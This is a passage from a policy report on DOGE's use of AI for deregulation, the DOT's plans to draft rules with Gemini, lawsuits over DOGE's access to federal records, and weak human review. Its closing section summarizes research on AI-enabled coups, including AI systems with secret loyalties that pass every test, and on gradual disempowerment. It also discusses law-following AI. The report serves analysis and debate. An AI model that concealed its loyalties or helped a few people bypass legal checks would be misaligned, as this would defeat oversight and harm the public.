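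The totals of 36 and 2.4 hours appear in FedScoop's report and fit the 93% saving and fifteenfold output claimed on the slide. FedScoop described them as the time needed to review more than 100,000 comments, but under the slide's heading they are totals for all four stages. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that DOGE's starting assumptions were "wildly incorrect", because comment review often took weeks even on rules the department was rushing. The slide doesn't show how many sections would share the 100,000 comments, so the size of the error is unclear. Half of the table was a forecast, as the slide gave August and September dates for the comment and final-rule tools.

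Some supporters of deregulation like the idea of using AI to cut rules more than they like DOGE's version of it. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025) describes enormous potential in using AI to find duplicate rules and rules that depart from statute. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of San Francisco, which had used AI to prune its rules. The city's code still required reports every two years on newspaper racks that no longer existed. But Cato rejects DOGE's estimate of $3.3 trillion a year in benefits. The estimate assumed that cutting half the rules would remove half of their cost, but deleting rules that nobody needs tends to save little, because those rules tend to cost little.

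### Drafting transport rules with Gemini

Leaders at the Department of Transportation wanted AI to write new rules as well as find old ones to repeal. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. One of them thought the sample document it produced was missing the actual text of the regulation.

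The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted a complete draft of a rule ready for White House review within 30 days of the first idea. According to meeting notes, he said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone." The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

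Hallucinated facts were the staff's most immediate worry, and the one that progress in AI helps with most. Zerzan's standard creates a different problem. A stronger model can produce a better draft in the same 20 minutes, but if leaders value volume over quality, nobody has much reason to check whether it is right. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

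### What reasoned decision-making requires

US law already has a test for missing reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency generally has to propose a rule, consider the public's comments and explain its final choice. Courts set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and they apply the same standard to repeals. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, sets out the Supreme Court's grounds for doing so:

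- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It ignored an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation contradicts the evidence.
- The explanation is too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

An agency can use AI and still meet this standard. Ascher argues that officials must independently confirm the reasoning in an AI draft, and that merely proofreading it may break the law. Ascher calls this argument reasonable but untested. If it is right, checking a draft could take as much human judgement as an ordinary rulemaking, which would remove much of the promised saving.

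Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* goes further, arguing that if a model relies on an improper factor, the agency has relied on it too, without any way of knowing. This is partly true of human drafters as well. Courts are reluctant to probe their thinking, so judges look at the agency's process instead. But colleagues can question a human drafter about a draft, whereas a model's account of its own reasoning may not match how it reached the answer. An official who uses a model's draft therefore has to check each reason against the evidence and be willing to defend it as the agency's own.

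Americans for Prosperity Foundation asks whether an agency gives public comments meaningful consideration if AI summarises and answers them and a staffer looks over the result. It also points out that courts usually hold an agency to the reasoning it published, so officials can't quietly fix a hallucination afterwards. Former federal officials have similarly warned that courts may overturn actions associated with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

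Challengers first have to find out that an agency used AI. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that they usually can't, because agencies don't disclose which rules AI helped draft and AI text can pass unnoticed. Courts also presume that officials have done their jobs properly, which made more sense when agencies clearly controlled the writing of their rules.

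Better models widen this gap. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, warns that if agencies' incentives stay the same, AI may give them better-looking justifications instead of better decisions. Flaws in those justifications would be harder for a judge to catch than invented citations in a clumsy draft.

### Weekly emails, Emirati laws and a virtual minister

In February 2025 OPM emailed federal employees asking for about five bullet points on what they had done the previous week. Musk wrote that he would treat silence as resignation, while OPM told agencies that replying was voluntary. NBC News reported a plan to feed the replies to a language model that would judge whether each job was necessary. Musk denied that a model was needed, and nobody has publicly confirmed that one decided who kept a job. OPM dropped the emails that August. Five bullet points don't contain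 enough information for any model to judge whether a job is necessary, so they would not have been a sound basis for dismissals.

The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office that would link the country's laws with court rulings and data on public services, so that AI could propose amendments. The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by up to 70%. AI could be very useful for finding conflicting laws, but someone still has to decide which should take precedence.

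Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement in September 2025, promising tenders free of corruption. The argument for this has some force because software has no finances or relatives to benefit, but people still write the tender criteria, enter the data and control the software, and any of them can be bribed. In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors put the head of the state agency that had built Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusations concern the conduct of officials, which remains a risk when software scores the bids.

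### When human review is real

Nearly every defence of these tools relies on human review, which M-25-21 also requires in some form for high-impact uses. A signature on a decision is weak evidence that someone reviewed it properly. Reviewers need time to read the material, enough expertise to spot what is wrong, and the power to stop a decision they disagree with.

SweetREX's own table allots half an hour of legal work per section to a draft that used to take ten hours, and 12 minutes to the comments. White House review is also shorter. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the office that reviews draft regulations now presumes its reviews will take 28 days for most deregulatory actions and 14 days for repeals of plainly unlawful rules. Agencies are to repeal those rules without first inviting comments, which removes another chance for someone to notice a mistake.

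At HUD, it took someone who knew the regulations to see that the tool had got them wrong. The Transportation Department has lost more than 100 attorneys since Trump returned to office, so it has fewer people who could catch such mistakes in a Gemini draft.

The power to say no is the hardest condition to verify from outside. SweetREX's slides promised that agency teams would "make all the decisions". But the guide treated a reviewer's objection as a suggested change, which DOGE staff would discuss with the reviewer and with lawyers "when they are available". The agency's own counsel also had to sign off, which gave objectors some protection, but the guide does not say who would prevail if DOGE refused to give way.

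Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who called human review "untenable", at least admits that there isn't time for it. Rojas's conditions for letting AI agents run alone include minimal privileges, continuous monitoring, a strong risk management framework, an analysis of the agency's networks and a buffer zone between internal and outside systems, Will reported. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping humans in the loop because AI poses a security threat.

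Rojas works in IT security, and the proposal may be reasonable for routine work on networks. Its safeguards limit what an agent can reach and help staff notice when it does something unusual, but they do not test whether a decision is correct. An agent could stay within its permissions, trigger no alarm and still recommend cancelling the contract for the ceiling lifts.

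## Checks on power: access to records and officials who can refuse

Even if AI saved money and made sound decisions, it could make a government harder to restrain by weakening two limits on its leaders. The first is that agencies keep records in separate systems, each for a stated purpose, so someone who gains control of one system doesn't see everything the state knows about a person. The second, the bureaucratic check, is that leaders need officials to carry out their orders, and those officials can object, delay, report or refuse.

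### When refusal is a check and when it is obstruction

Suppose a president orders a benefits agency to give a new team access to its payment records, and the official who runs the system thinks this is a mistake. If the order is lawful, quietly delaying it for six months is the obstruction DOGE's advocates complain about. But an official who refuses an order that breaks a statute is upholding a decision of Congress. Federal law protects employees from punishment for refusing an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation.

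An official who doubts that an order is lawful must act before any court has ruled on it. If the official refuses openly and gives legal reasons, a superior or a judge can settle the question. Quiet delay prevents that review, even if the order later turns out to be unlawful.

In early 2025, DOGE staff sought "unprecedented" access to personal data at the Social Security Administration, career officials resisted and then resigned, and a new acting administrator granted the access, according to the court opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration, and How Inferior Courts Should Treat* (2026). Nearly two years later, no court had made a final ruling on whether the officials who resisted were right about the law.

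Legal protection for officials who refuse is also weaker if the president can dismiss them anyway. The administration has fired immigration judges, arguing that Article II of the Constitution allows it. In December 2026 a federal judge let one of them challenge the dismissal, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*.

### What the Privacy Act requires

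The main law limiting how federal agencies share personal records is the Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed after Watergate. An agency may not disclose a person's records to anyone else, including another agency, unless that person consents or a listed exception applies. The main exception at issue in the DOGE lawsuits covers an agency's own officers and employees who need a record to do their jobs. The Act also requires agencies to keep records secure.

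Much therefore depended on whether DOGE staff were employees of the agencies whose records they opened and whether their work required those records, and neither was obvious. Some worked at several agencies at once, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *AFL-CIO v. Department of Labor* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services gave one of them administrator access to its grant payment system on his second day there. It later gave a colleague access to Medicare patients' names, diagnosis codes and medical notes. In March 2026 the judge declined to rule for either side on the access claims because the parties still disputed important facts.

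### The lawsuits and where they stand

Most early rulings on DOGE were interim orders, which keep things as they are while a case continues. To decide whether to grant one, judges predict who will win and consider whether the harm could be remedied later. Whether an agency broke the law is settled only in a final judgment.

Nineteen states sued in February 2025 over DOGE's access to the Treasury's payment systems. A judge barred DOGE staff from the systems the next day, and two weeks later Judge Jeannette Vargas replaced that order with a preliminary injunction. She declined to stop DOGE from developing ways to halt payments, because the harm the states had shown was the exposure of their bank details, according to SDNY Blog's *Judge Vargas Grants Preliminary Injunction Limiting DOGE Access to U.S. Treasury Systems*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*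 reports that she later loosened the injunction in stages to admit DOGE staff who had completed required training and vetting.

The government eventually won both this case and a separate one brought by unions, on grounds that did not depend on whether the access was lawful. The states' suit ended in September 2026, when the court held that DOGE's dissolution had made the access claims moot (Law360's *NY Judge Dismisses States' DOGE Treasury Data Access Suit*). The unions lost in March because they had not shown a "final agency action", which they needed to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026)).

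In the case over Office of Personnel Management (OPM) records, by contrast, the court ruled against the government. OPM holds background checks, medical files, bank details and other records on tens of millions of current, former and aspiring federal workers, and about 20 DOGE staff had received access. Judge Denise Cote issued an interim order against DOGE's access in June 2025. In her final finding on October 20, 2026, she ruled that OPM had broken the Privacy Act's rules on both disclosure and security, as Trujillo (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, explains in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*.

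The government argued that these people were OPM employees who needed the records to modernise the agency. Cote found that earlier modernisation projects had managed without such access, and that the government had never connected the data to the DOGE staff's duties. Its lawyers "barely defend its legality", she wrote, as quoted by Rogelberg (2026) in Fortune. They relied more on later events. OPM (2025) told the court that it had removed the access and tightened its controls. In July 2026 the government added that it had found no evidence that anyone had extracted or improperly shared the plaintiffs' data, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026).

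Cote did not accept that this ended the case. The executive order that created DOGE's temporary organisation left its other provisions in force after the expiry date, so she concluded that the expiry "narrows, but does not eliminate" the chance of a repeat. She also noticed that OPM's improvements tended to coincide with court deadlines, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). Her view is hard to reconcile with the Treasury dismissal a month earlier by the same federal court in New York.

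Cote has not yet decided on a remedy. The workers want OPM to delete any extracted data, while the government says no further relief is needed. The government did win on one of the workers' claims, that DOGE had acted beyond its legal powers.

The Social Security case is further from being resolved. A district court blocked DOGE's access in March 2025, and on June 6 the Supreme Court lifted the block while the appeal continued. The Washington Times (2025) reported that DOGE had argued it needed the data to find fraud and erroneous payments. In April 2026 an appeals court vacated the injunction. Its majority accepted that opening someone's records without authority is a real injury, much like going through their wallet, but thought that damages or a later court order might remedy it. The Supreme Court and appeals court rulings were both interim.

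The district judge then allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence. In its *Motion to Rescind or Stay Court’s April 14 Order as Improvidently Granted* (2026), the Social Security Administration argued that the case was moot because the agency no longer had a DOGE team. In *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration*, Hollander (2026) refused to rescind the order.

In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about whether DOGE can withhold its records from the public. The outcome will affect how much outsiders can learn about DOGE without a leak or a lawsuit of their own.

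### What the Supreme Court did not know

In January 2026 the government corrected several statements that officials had made in the Social Security case. Swift (2026), in *AFSCME v. SSA*, a letter from a lawyer for the plaintiffs, forwarded the corrections to the appeals court. They include these admissions:

- For ten days in March 2025, DOGE staff shared data through Cloudflare, an outside service that the agency had not approved for its data. The agency cannot tell exactly what they shared or whether copies remain.
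- A DOGE team member emailed the Department of Homeland Security an encrypted file that probably held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, and copied in Steve Davis, the DOGE adviser.
- Another searched personal records on the morning of March 24, four days after the court had ordered the access to stop.
- One signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. The agency had not reviewed or approved it.

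These events all happened before the Supreme Court's June 2025 order, but the justices did not know about them. When the appeals court ruled in April 2026, six dissenting judges thought the corrected facts should have counted. Judge Robert King wrote for them that the government had given the district court "patently false information", as quoted in Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026). The majority called the admissions "alarming" but left them for the lower court to address. The agency says officials believed their statements when they made them.

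It is less clear what happened after the Supreme Court's order. Chuck Borges, then the agency's chief data officer, alleged that DOGE staff copied a live database with details of more than 300 million people to a cloud server that lacked independent security controls. Borges resigned in August 2025 and has filed a retaliation complaint, according to Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026). Another whistleblower accused a former DOGE member of planning to take data on citizens to a job with a contractor. No court has ruled on either allegation.

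### Which harms are proven

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and co-author Davi Ottenheimer called DOGE a national cyberattack in a February 2025 essay. They worried about how much DOGE staff could access, and even more about the removal of the officials and controls that would reveal misuse. Security engineers normally divide a sensitive task between people so that nobody can both make a change and hide it. This safeguard fails when one team can open the records, bypass the approved channels and replace anyone who objects.

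The Social Security admissions confirm much of this. DOGE staff bypassed approved channels, and the agency lost track of data. Security experts' worst fear, that a foreign government or criminals would obtain the records, remains unproven. The agency's commissioner, Bisignano (2026), told the Senate that searches of emails and forensic copies of hardware had found no evidence that data reached the political group. That is reassuring about the voter agreement, but the agency was unable to reconstruct what passed through Cloudflare.

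Civil liberties groups worry more about what the government itself could do by combining records. Musk argued for joining databases because he said fraud flourishes when they "don't talk to each other". He had a point, since comparing payments with death records can stop money going to the dead. But joined databases also let an official look up a person's tax, health and immigration history together. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune in 2025 that this would give the government "unprecedented power and control".

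AI makes combined records more useful for both good and bad purposes. Investigators once had to choose whom to look into because reading a file took hours. A language model could read the notes in millions of files and list everyone who fits a description, such as benefit claimants who have also joined protests. So far this is a fear, and the rulings against DOGE's access did not find that anyone had used AI this way.

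Errors in combined data have already affected people. The administration rebuilt SAVE, a system that Congress created in 1986 to check immigration status, into a national citizenship tool linked to Social Security records. NPR found that it sometimes wrongly flagged citizens. The League of Women Voters, which sued, points out that Social Security's citizenship data is incomplete for naturalised citizens and people born before 1981, so states that rely on it could remove lawful voters from their rolls.

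In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the administration had broken the law in creating the database, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information*. In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused by two votes to one to suspend her ruling, partly because the government had raised its main arguments too late. The court has not yet decided the appeal itself.

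### What Congress can do

Democrats were in the minority in both houses during 2025 and 2026, so they could ask agencies for documents but could not issue subpoenas on their own. In March 2025, Democrats on the House Oversight Committee sent about two dozen requests about DOGE's use of AI. Agencies had no legal duty to answer them. Senate Democrats under Gary Peters learned more from whistleblowers and visits to agencies. Their September 2025 report disclosed an internal Social Security assessment, made before any known breach, that put the chance of a catastrophic effect from the cloud database between 35% and 65%.

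The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) wrote to Bisignano on January 27 about the corrections, and he answered within two weeks. He disclosed that the agency's acting chief information officer, one of the officials responsible for protecting the data, had signed the voter agreement and had left in June 2025.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Their committee chairs can then subpoena records and witnesses, including the many DOGE staff who have left government, and their majorities can attach conditions to agencies' funding. But the administration can fight a subpoena in court for months, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute someone who defies one, and Trump can veto legislation.

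### The argument about AI and power concentration

Some AI safety researchers think that a bigger danger lies in automating the officials themselves. Their concern is power concentration, a shift of control over decisions to fewer people, with fewer others able to stop them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Leaders need many people to carry out large projects, including unlawful ones.
2. Some of those people can refuse, or tell others what is going on.
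3. AI that does their work and obeys whoever controls it removes the need for them.
4. So a few people could do much more than before, and could do it unlawfully if they chose.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought develop this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In their central scenario, leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. They also consider AI systems that pass every test despite having secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable AI. For all three routes, they assume AI more capable than the tools DOGE had in 2025.

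DOGE's record supports the first premise. Its staff needed people inside agencies to open accounts for them, and Social Security officials who resisted delayed them. But one willing acting administrator was enough to overcome that resistance, so the power to refuse was weaker than the second premise might suggest. Officials had more effect by reporting concerns. Borges's disclosure alerted the public months before the government made admissions that partly corroborated it. The agency found the voter agreement in its own review.

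The third premise is still untested, because DOGE has not shown that AI has made officials unnecessary. It relied on people, including roughly ten at Social Security and twenty at OPM, and the language models that sorted contracts and regulations had no authority to cancel or repeal anything. DOGE's experience is evidence that a small team with broad access can do something unlawful, and that replacing a few reluctant officials with willing ones may be enough to make this possible.

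How much automation would weaken the check depends on the job. A coup requires people who can arrest, prosecute or fight, and software that drafts job announcements doesn't replace any of them. Automating immigration decisions, tax investigations or the search for suspects in combined records would weaken the check much more, because officials in those jobs decide whom the state acts against.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, raises a similar worry about something that could happen without anyone planning it. States serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI takes over that work one sensible step at a time, governments may have less reason to respond to people. The federal job cuts fit this pattern only in part. AI was brought in to fill some of the gaps, but the administration chose to make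 the cuts, and the government still depends on people's taxes.

### Objections and law-following AI

The advocates' constitutional argument is also an objection here, since officials who can stop unlawful orders can stop lawful ones too. This is a good reason to want lawful orders carried out reliably. But it doesn't justify AI that carries out every order, because presidents have no mandate to break the law.

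Others reply that courts and Congress would remain. They did restrain DOGE. Judges made the Treasury vet DOGE staff, and OPM withdrew the access that Cote had blocked. But Cote's final ruling came about 20 months after the lawsuit was filed, long after DOGE had gained access to the records, and the Supreme Court acted on Social Security without knowing what the agency would later admit. Judges and committees learn what happens inside agencies largely from the people who work there, so having fewer officials would leave them with fewer witnesses. In a follow-up essay, Kulveit complains that people often answer a worry about one institution by assuming that another will step in, without asking whether AI has weakened that one too.

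A more promising reply is to build the check into the AI, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025). The paper argues that AI agents should refuse to break the law for the people they serve, especially when they work for governments. Such an agent wouldn't delay lawful orders it disliked, and it wouldn't fear losing its job for refusing unlawful ones. If it worked as intended, it could satisfy both sides of the argument about obstruction.

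An AI agent that refuses illegal orders has to follow someone's interpretation of the law, and it is hard to decide whose. A February 2025 executive order made the president's and attorney general's legal interpretations binding on executive branch employees. If the administration had told an agent set to follow those interpretations that the access at OPM was legal, the agent would have approved it, though Judge Cote found it unlawful. An agent that relied on its own reading would sometimes be wrong, and its maker would gain influence over what the government can do. Limiting refusals to clear violations, such as acting against a court order, would avoid many of these disputes, but the agent would then carry out some orders of doubtful legality.

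AI could also keep better records than people do. If every search and file transfer had gone through a system that logged it, the Social Security Administration might now know what its DOGE team shared. But DOGE staff did not use the approved channels, and a log of those channels would have missed the Cloudflare links. Logs help only if staff cannot bypass the system or erase them, and if an inspector, court or committee outside the chain of command can read them.
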